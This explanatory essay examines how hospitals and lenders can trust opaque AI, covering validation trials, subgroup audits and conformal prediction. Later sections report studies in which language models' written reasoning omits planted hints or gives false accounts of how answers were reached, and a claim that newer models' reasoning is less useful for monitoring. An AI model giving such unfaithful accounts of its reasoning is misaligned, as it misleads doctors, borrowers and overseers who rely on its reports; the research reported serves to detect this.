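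MASAI is strong evidence that a hospital can use AI safely without knowing how it calculates its scores. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram and saw the AI's marks, so the trial can't show how well the software would work alone, or whether the marks contributed to the result. The trial also used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, its radiologists were fairly experienced, and it collected no data on ethnicity. England began a larger trial in November 2026, which is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

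### Averages that hide a failing group

The missing data on ethnicity matters because a system can be accurate on average and still fail one group of patients. Suppose a system diagnoses 10,000 patients and is right for 97.4% of the 9,500 in one group but only 50% of the 500 in another. Its overall accuracy is still about 95%.

| Group | Patients | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 9,500 | 9,253 | 247 |
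| Smaller | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 9,503 | 497 |

A diagnostic system can be 95% accurate overall and still be wrong for half the patients in a smaller group. This happens when the group makes up 5% of the patients and has half the errors, and for a yes-or-no diagnosis it means the system does no better than chance for these patients.

A subgroup audit, which reports results separately for each group, would expose this only if it included enough patients from the smaller group. A random sample of 200 patients would contain about ten of them. If the system were right for five of those ten, its true accuracy for the group could plausibly be from about 20% to 80%. The hospital would have to seek out more of these patients.

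*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's second sepsis model on 198,494 visits to the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. By the definition of sepsis used to train the model, its AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who had about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. The overall figure was higher largely because two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Few of them had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below seriously ill patients. Differences by sex and race were much smaller, so an audit limited to those categories would have missed the main weakness.

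Audits can also reveal that a model predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used program that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. It compared the program's risk scores with signs of uncontrolled illness and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the difference would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

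The program predicted the cost of each patient's care and used cost as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them, and an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by checking the scores against illness, which doesn't require explaining any individual score.

The case also shows a weakness of testing. The program could have passed a validation that compared predicted costs with actual costs. A list of influential inputs might not have revealed the problem either, since past illness and past spending would both look like sensible reasons. Asking what the developers had designed the program to predict, as Selbst and Barocas recommend, would have been more useful.

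### Watching a model in use

A test measures a model's performance on past patients. The hospital may later replace its scanners, treat different people or encounter a new disease. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi warned that when a new disease appears, models can suddenly start to give wrong predictions if nobody updates them fast enough. Monitoring is meant to catch such changes. Dutta and colleagues, for instance, recalculated a model's AUC every week for over five months and found no decline.

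Monitoring becomes harder once people act on a model's output. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used counts these orders as part of the evidence for the diagnosis, so the response to a false alarm can help make the alarm look correct. Conversely, if an alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the records will show a false alarm.

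Dutta and colleagues avoided both problems by running the model silently, so it scored every patient but no doctor saw the scores. Hospitals can do this more easily before launch than after. Wong and colleagues couldn't silence the alerts at their four sites because doctors already depended on them for patient care.

Hospitals and banks also need to know when a supplier changes its model, because an earlier test may not apply to the new version. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an advisory group of firms and experts said that suppliers often make changes at short notice and that firms have little control over these changes.

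### Letting the system decline to answer

In a talk, Ghassemi proposed a different kind of transparency, in which doctors learn when a model is likely to be wrong. A system could go further and give no answer in those cases, leaving them to a person. But a model's reported probability is not a reliable guide to when it is wrong by itself, because many models are overconfident.

Conformal prediction can correct this by replacing a single answer with a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A hospital might take 99 past scans that the model has never seen and whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed. For each scan, it subtracts the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1, so a larger result means a worse error. It then takes the 90th smallest of the 99 results. If that result is 0.75, the software lists, for each new scan, every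 diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.25.

If the model gives a new scan a 90% probability of cancer, the list contains only "cancer". If it gives 60%, the list contains both "cancer" and "no cancer", and the software sends the scan to a radiologist without an answer.

In general, with n past cases and an accepted error rate of α, the hospital takes the result at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is

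P(the list contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee holds for any model, however complex, because it rests on how the results rank. If the new scan comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its result is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when all the results are sorted from lowest to highest. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes the correct diagnosis.

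The guarantee rests on the assumption that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order in which the cases arrived doesn't matter. A new scanner or a new disease breaks that assumption, so the guarantee may fail when the hospital most needs it. The 90% is also an average over patients, so, like the 95% in the earlier example, it can hide poor results in one group. The hospital can fix this by repeating the calculation for each group, but only for groups it has thought of.

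The 90% guarantee applies to all the lists together, so fewer than 90% of the definite answers may be right. Suppose the software lists both diagnoses for 40% of scans. Those lists can't be wrong, so all the errors fall on the other 60%. If 10% of all lists are wrong, one in six of the definite answers is wrong.

Withholding unreliable scores also has a drawback. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the second sepsis model's scores during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. In the tests by Wong and colleagues, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, began in that period. The rule kept unreliable scores from doctors, but it also left those patients without a useful warning, and the AUCs don't include them.

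### Appeals and liability

Even if nobody can explain the model, a patient can ask for a second reading of a scan, and a court can make a hospital or manufacturer pay for harm. Both remedies have limits, and testing doesn't remove them.

Appeals don't help patients whom the software wrongly cleared, because they have no reason to appeal. Refused borrowers know they might need to, but even if testing shows that errors are rare, they can't make a useful case without knowing the main reasons for the refusal.

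Liability encourages testing if it falls on whoever could have done the test. Epic could check its first sepsis model at the hospitals that helped develop it, while each customer could check the model only on its own patients. Epic would have less reason to look for weaknesses if customers bore all the liability, and a hospital might not bother with a local test if Epic bore all of it. It seems better to hold the supplier responsible for the performance it advertises, and the hospital responsible for checking the model locally and for how staff respond to alerts.

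### Can lenders copy medicine?

Babic and colleagues direct their argument mainly at health care, because medical models often use very complex data, errors can do unusually serious harm, and medicine already has established ways to prove that a product works. Credit scoring mostly uses tables of data, on which readable models usually do about as well as opaque ones. A wrongly refused mortgage can do serious harm too. Lenders have the most trouble with the third difference, their lack of comparable established ways to prove that a product works.

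A hospital can usually find out whether a patient had the disease, but a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose a lender's old model approved 700 of 1,000 applicants, and a new model would approve 650 of those 700 and 70 of the 300 the old model refused.

| Old model | New model | Applicants | Does the lender know who repaid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Would approve | 650 | Yes |
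| Approved | Would refuse | 50 | Yes |
| Refused | Would approve | 70 | No |
| Refused | Would refuse | 230 | No |

The lender can check whether the new model is right to reject 50 of its existing borrowers, but not whether the 70 new approvals are right or whether both models are wrongly refusing some of the remaining 230. Running the new model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did, wouldn't let the lender check these either.

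A lender could test its refusals with a randomised experiment, approving 100 of its next 2,000 refused applicants at random and recording how many repaid. But if 25 of them defaulted on loans of $4,000 without repaying anything, the experiment would cost $100,000 and leave 25 people with damaged credit records. Such trials are rare, probably in part because of the cost.

Monitoring is also slow when outcomes take years to appear. Hospitals can check a sepsis prediction within hours or days, but a borrower may default on a mortgage after ten years. Lenders often use a shorter measure, such as serious late payment within two years, which can't show how borrowers will cope with a recession in year five. By the time monitoring reveals that a model underestimated the risk of default, the lender may have used it for thousands of other loans.

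Babic and colleagues also make an exception that seems to apply to much of lending. In their example, a model uses predicted kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines. Because the decision has to be fair as well as accurate, they would use an interpretable model, even if it were somewhat less accurate. They contrast this with software that detects irregular heartbeats, where accuracy matters more than understanding. A bank's refusal to lend is more like the dialysis case, because it denies someone a benefit under a rule that the bank should be able to defend.

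Lenders can still adopt parts of the medical approach. They can test a model on loans made after the period it was trained on, and compare approval and default rates across groups. American guidance allows bank validators to judge some models by comparing their results with those of other models. None of this replaces the legal duty to give refused applicants specific reasons.

### Supervisors' doubts about human review

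Many banks treat a "human in the loop", a person who checks what the AI does, as the final safeguard. In 2026 several financial supervisors questioned whether this can work at scale. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability.

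Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, made a similar point in June about AI agents that trade or make payments on their own. According to Seers (2026), she said that relying on a human in the loop for every action was "unlikely to be realistic" and that existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents. Extracts from the speech published by the law firm Burges Salmon show that she also considered it unsettled who should be liable when an agent makes a wrong or fraudulent transaction. Assigning liability, the obvious alternative to checking every action, is therefore not ready to be relied on either.

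Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the FSB's draft list of 12 sound practices, published the same month, includes human oversight alongside explainability and performance management. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the advice on oversight as shaped by how much people can review at scale. Using one AI system to monitor another would reduce the staff's workload, but somebody would have to validate the monitor.

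These doubts apply less to loan refusals, which are far fewer than payments and don't have to happen in milliseconds. But a lender that refuses 5,000 applications a day would need about 100 people to give each refusal ten minutes, and those people would also be prone to over-rely on the system. A lender could make better use of fewer staff by having them review appeals and a random sample of refusals, with enough time and authority to overturn a decision.

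### Conditions nobody tested

Critics object that a test covers only the conditions somebody thought to include. The COVID-19 detectors did well on X-rays from familiar sources but failed on others. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. If a system makes no dangerous errors in 3,000 test cases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, or 100 such errors among 100,000 patients. Someone who understood how the system worked might foresee a failure that no test had included.

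Supporters of testing can reply that explanations don't reliably reveal such failures either. A heat map can look normal even when the network relies on a shortcut, and Epic's first sepsis model failed despite being a logistic regression. Medicine handles the same uncertainty about new drugs by continuing to collect reports of harm after approval. Relying on testing also doesn't mean giving up explanations. Ghassemi thinks they are useful for auditing models and finding their flaws, and objects mainly to doctors relying on them when treating a patient.

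The reply works well against post-hoc explanations but less well against readable models. Monitoring detects a failure only after it has affected people, but someone who can read a model can sometimes correct it beforehand. For instance, if the cancer algorithm that relied on patients' addresses were readable, a hospital could reconsider how much weight to give the address as soon as the toxic factory closed, before anyone had unnecessary surgery.

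## Do language models that write out their reasoning meet the need for explanation?

A doctor who describes a patient to a language model can get a diagnosis and a paragraph of reasons for it. A loan officer can get a credit memo that recommends refusal and cites the applicant's debts and two late payments. These texts are much easier to read than a heat map or a chart of SHAP values. But the model produces its reasons the same way it produces its answer, by choosing likely tokens, and nothing in that process ensures that the reasons describe how it reached the answer.

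Reasons that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. Many current models instead write a chain of thought first, a series of steps leading to the answer. Each new token depends on the text before it, so these steps can affect the answer, whereas a SHAP chart never affects the score it explains. But the network also does a lot of calculation to produce each token, and none of that calculation appears in the text.

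Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is 16 cm, but then adds 13 cm, the correct length, and gets the right perimeter of 30 cm. Following the written steps would give 33 cm, so the model must have found the 13 in a way it didn't write down. Barez and colleagues expect the answer to depend on the written steps, and the steps to include every factor critical to it, though not every internal operation.

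### Where hospitals and lenders use them

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) report in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* that hospitals are piloting language models for administrative work, decision support and patient education. They think the most widespread medical use is probably informal, by patients who ask ChatGPT or Claude for advice. These patients have no clinician with them to question a persuasive but false explanation.

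FinRegLab found that large US banks mostly keep generative AI out of credit decisions. The main US guidance on model risk doesn't cover generative AI. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), however, describes a language model tuned to decide mortgage applications and explain its decisions. The model predicted nearly as well as strong tree ensembles and better than GPT-5. Underwriters and prospective customers preferred its explanations to those of an untuned model on clarity, trust and other measures, but that doesn't show that the explanations were faithful to how the model reached its decisions.

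Many researchers treat written reasoning as an account of how a model works. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods, the latest from June 2025. In 217 of them, a central claim depended on the written steps reflecting the model's actual calculation. The share was higher in medical AI (14 of 35 papers) and about average in law and finance (3 of 13).

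### Planted hints

Researchers can test a model's written reasoning by adding something to the prompt that influences its answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. The models then often chose that position for new questions too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations did not mention the pattern and instead gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

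In a 2025 study, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave language models questions with a hint that stated the answer. The models usually chose the hinted answer, though they would often have chosen another without the hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Reasoning models write a long draft, often called thinking tokens, before the visible reply, and the reply may leave out some of what the draft contains. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested models with publicly available weights and searched both texts for words about the hint. Such words appeared in 87.5% of the drafts and 28.6% of the replies. A hospital that stored only the replies would therefore lose much of the evidence about what had influenced them.

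A keyword search can mislead because a draft may mention a hint only to dismiss it. *Lie to Me* (2026) applies a stricter rule that requires the written steps to give the hint as a reason for the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that results also vary with where and how the hint appears. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. An explanation that omits a hint is incomplete, but the factors it mentions may still have affected the answer.

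### Tests on medical questions

Afolabi and colleagues ran a hint test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models got 86% to 92% of them right. The researchers then added a line saying that a particular wrong option was correct.

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
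|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

It isn't surprising that a model follows a plain statement from its user, but it is more serious when the model's written reasoning leaves out that influence. Suppose a referral letter gives a diagnosis of migraine, and the model gives the same diagnosis but cites only the patient's symptoms. The doctor would think that two independent opinions matched, when the model had repeated the letter.

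The same team tried Turpin's trick of making B the right answer in every example. It had almost no effect, since the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. Newer models may be more robust, or the exam questions may have been easier than Turpin's tasks.

In another experiment, the models had to support each reasoning step with an exact quotation from the question. When the researchers blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again, the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, describes faithfulness as the clearest gap in such evaluations and this method as the closest thing yet to a solution.

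Afolabi and colleagues see these results as a sign of after-the-fact rationalisation, partly because removing a passage corrected a larger share of wrong answers than it spoiled of right ones. But because the models had few wrong answers to correct, overall accuracy still fell by 1 to 5 points. Exam questions also often contain several clues to the same disease, so a good doctor might give the same diagnosis with any one of them missing. The researchers accept that removing one passage at a time gives only a lower limit on how much the steps matter.

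*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test with six models and 150 questions. In one case, GPT-4o-mini diagnosed a newborn with DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited the baby's facial abnormalities and heart defect among its reasons. Removing the heart defect from the question changed the answer, but removing the facial abnormalities didn't. Across all the models, removing a cited concept changed the answer in only 23.3% of cases.

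The share was lower for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language. A simpler possibility is that a model unsure of its answer may change it after almost any edit, or even when asked again. One of the six models gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs, so some of the apparent influence of cited concepts was probably chance.

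In a comparison between models, pairs agreed on the answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited, though differences in wording may explain part of the low overlap. A hospital that used one model to check another would often find that the two agreed on the diagnosis but gave different reasons.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit explanations that models write about themselves, partly because small changes in the input can affect the output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answer to a similar question. Seeing the explanation made the predictions 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate. For the models whose explanations helped most, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

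Written reasoning contains information about how a model behaves, which could help a validator, but it may be wrong about an individual refusal.

### Checking a lender's language model

A US lender has to give the factors it actually considered, so it can't rely on a language model's own explanation without checking it. The lender can test the model like any other black box, by changing the applicant's details and seeing whether the decision changes. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) does this with SHAP and treats the model's own explanation as an unverified claim. If SHAP and the model's explanation disagree, the lender has a reason to investigate, though SHAP could be the misleading one.

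*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) makes the same comparison for three small language models. The models predicted loan repayment with AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.67, so a lender would have little reason to prefer them to a scorecard even if their explanations were faithful.

A model can also be biased without showing it in its written reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for factors that change a model's decisions but never appear in the written steps. It tests models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 artificial loan applications, and reports hidden biases in hiring. Suppose a lender changes only the applicant's religion in 1,000 files, and 50 approvals become refusals while 20 refusals become approvals. If religion had no effect, the changes should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would rarely happen by chance. The model's written reasons might still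 all concern income and debt, so an auditor who read only those reasons would find nothing wrong.

### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability tries to study a model's calculations directly, by finding parts of the network that correspond to recognisable concepts and tracing how they affect each other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for it in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that opacity keeps AI out of some high-stakes financial work and is a legal barrier in mortgage assessment, where decisions must be explainable. That is too strong for black boxes in general, since American lenders already use them with SHAP. It is more accurate for a language model that reads an applicant's whole file, because the lender can't easily list the inputs to test.

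Single units in a language model seldom have a clear meaning. The model represents more concepts than it has units, so each unit takes part in many concepts, an arrangement called superposition. Researchers separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a very large collection. These patterns are called features. In a common version, training makes this total as small as possible:

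|x − Σ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the list of numbers in the layer, dᵢ is the pattern for feature i, and fᵢ, which is never negative, is how strongly that feature is active. The first term measures how badly the features reproduce x, and the second penalises using many of them.

Suppose a layer had just two units, each with a value of 2. A "fever" feature uses only the first unit, a "cough" feature only the second, and a "pneumonia" feature both equally. Fever and cough at strength 2 each would reproduce the layer perfectly, and so would pneumonia alone at about 2.8. The penalty is proportional to total strength, which is 4 for fever and cough and 2.8 for pneumonia, so the autoencoder uses pneumonia. That is a reasonable guess about how the model organises its concepts, but the layer's values are not enough to confirm it.

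Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it. They can also strengthen or weaken it and see how the output changes. Groups of connected features, known as circuits, show some of the steps in a calculation. For instance, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin.

This work can expose false explanations. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it gave the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, and left out the lookup.

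Biologists can use the same tools on models that predict DNA or protein sequences. Amodei notes that the patterns in these sequences are often hard for people to understand. In Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, researchers found features that mark the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that cells keep in the finished messenger RNA, and introns, the parts they cut out. Biologists already knew about these boundaries, so they could check the features against them. They would need an experiment to test a feature that matched nothing known.

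Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, about 3% of the billion or more concepts he thinks even a small model may contain. A lender that found a feature for an applicant's nationality could weaken it and see whether the decision changed, but failing to find one would be little evidence that the model ignored nationality.

Amodei was willing to bet strongly that, within five to ten years, researchers would be able to use interpretability to diagnose faults in advanced models reliably. Two leading research teams have since prioritised more limited goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had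 mainly aimed to understand networks fully, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. If this trend continues, written reasoning will leave out more of what produced the answer. The new interpretability work is meant to catch and investigate misbehaviour, so it is unlikely to give patients or borrowers the reasons for decisions about them soon.

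### Sources a reader can check

A language model can cite a source for each claim, such as a clinical guideline or a line in the patient's record, so the doctor can check the claim without knowing how the model reached it. For example, if the model recommends a lower dose of a drug because the patient's kidneys are weak, and cites a guideline and a blood test, the doctor can confirm in a minute that both exist and support the recommendation. The doctor may also notice that the blood test is a year old.

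A source that the model left out is much harder to notice. If the model omitted a newer blood test showing that the kidneys had recovered, its recommendation could be wrong even though every citation was accurate. The doctor would have to search the record to find the test, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

Citations also don't show what produced the answer. The quotations in the experiment by Afolabi and colleagues were a kind of citation, and blacking them out one at a time usually left the answer unchanged. This may not matter much in medicine, because a sound guideline and an up-to-date test justify the lower dose however the model found them. It does matter in lending, where a bank statement can prove that the applicant missed two payments, but the notice would still be false if the model refused them because of their postcode.

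### Letting a readable model decide

A lender can avoid that problem by keeping the language model out of the decision. In one design, a conventional credit model makes the decision, SHAP ranks the factors, and a language model puts the ranking into words. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* explains that this is appealing because neither loan officers nor applicants read lists of signed numbers, but warns that a fluent reason with no basis in the data can be more persuasive than the correct one. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) tested whether language models could work out the ranking themselves and concluded that they are better suited to describing a ranking that someone can audit.

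The lender can then compare each sentence with the ranking and reject a text that mentions a factor missing from it, such as unemployment. But the text can't be more faithful to the model than the SHAP values it is based on.

Alternatively, the language model can gather the evidence and leave the decision to an interpretable model. For example, it could read a specialist's report on an EEG and mark which of the six findings in the 2HELPS2B seizure score are present, quoting the sentence that supports each one. The scorecard would then add up the points. A doctor could check all six entries and the arithmetic without needing to know how the language model works.

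Mistakes in reading can still change the result. If the model overlooked a suspected recent seizure, a patient with a score of 2 would get a 1. The predicted risk would fall from 27% to 12%, and the recommended recording time from at least 24 hours to 12. If the model got each finding right 98% of the time and its errors were independent, about 11% of forms would contain at least one mistake. Findings wrongly marked as present are easy to catch because the quoted sentence won't support them, but missed findings have no quotation to check, so someone would have to reread a sample of the full reports.

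This design also leaves out any information the scorecard doesn't cover. A loan applicant might enclose a letter explaining that both missed payments fell during a stay in hospital. A language model making the decision could take the letter into account, though nobody could be sure how much the letter affected the decision. If the scorecard had no line for the letter, a loan officer would have to read it and decide whether to overrule the score.
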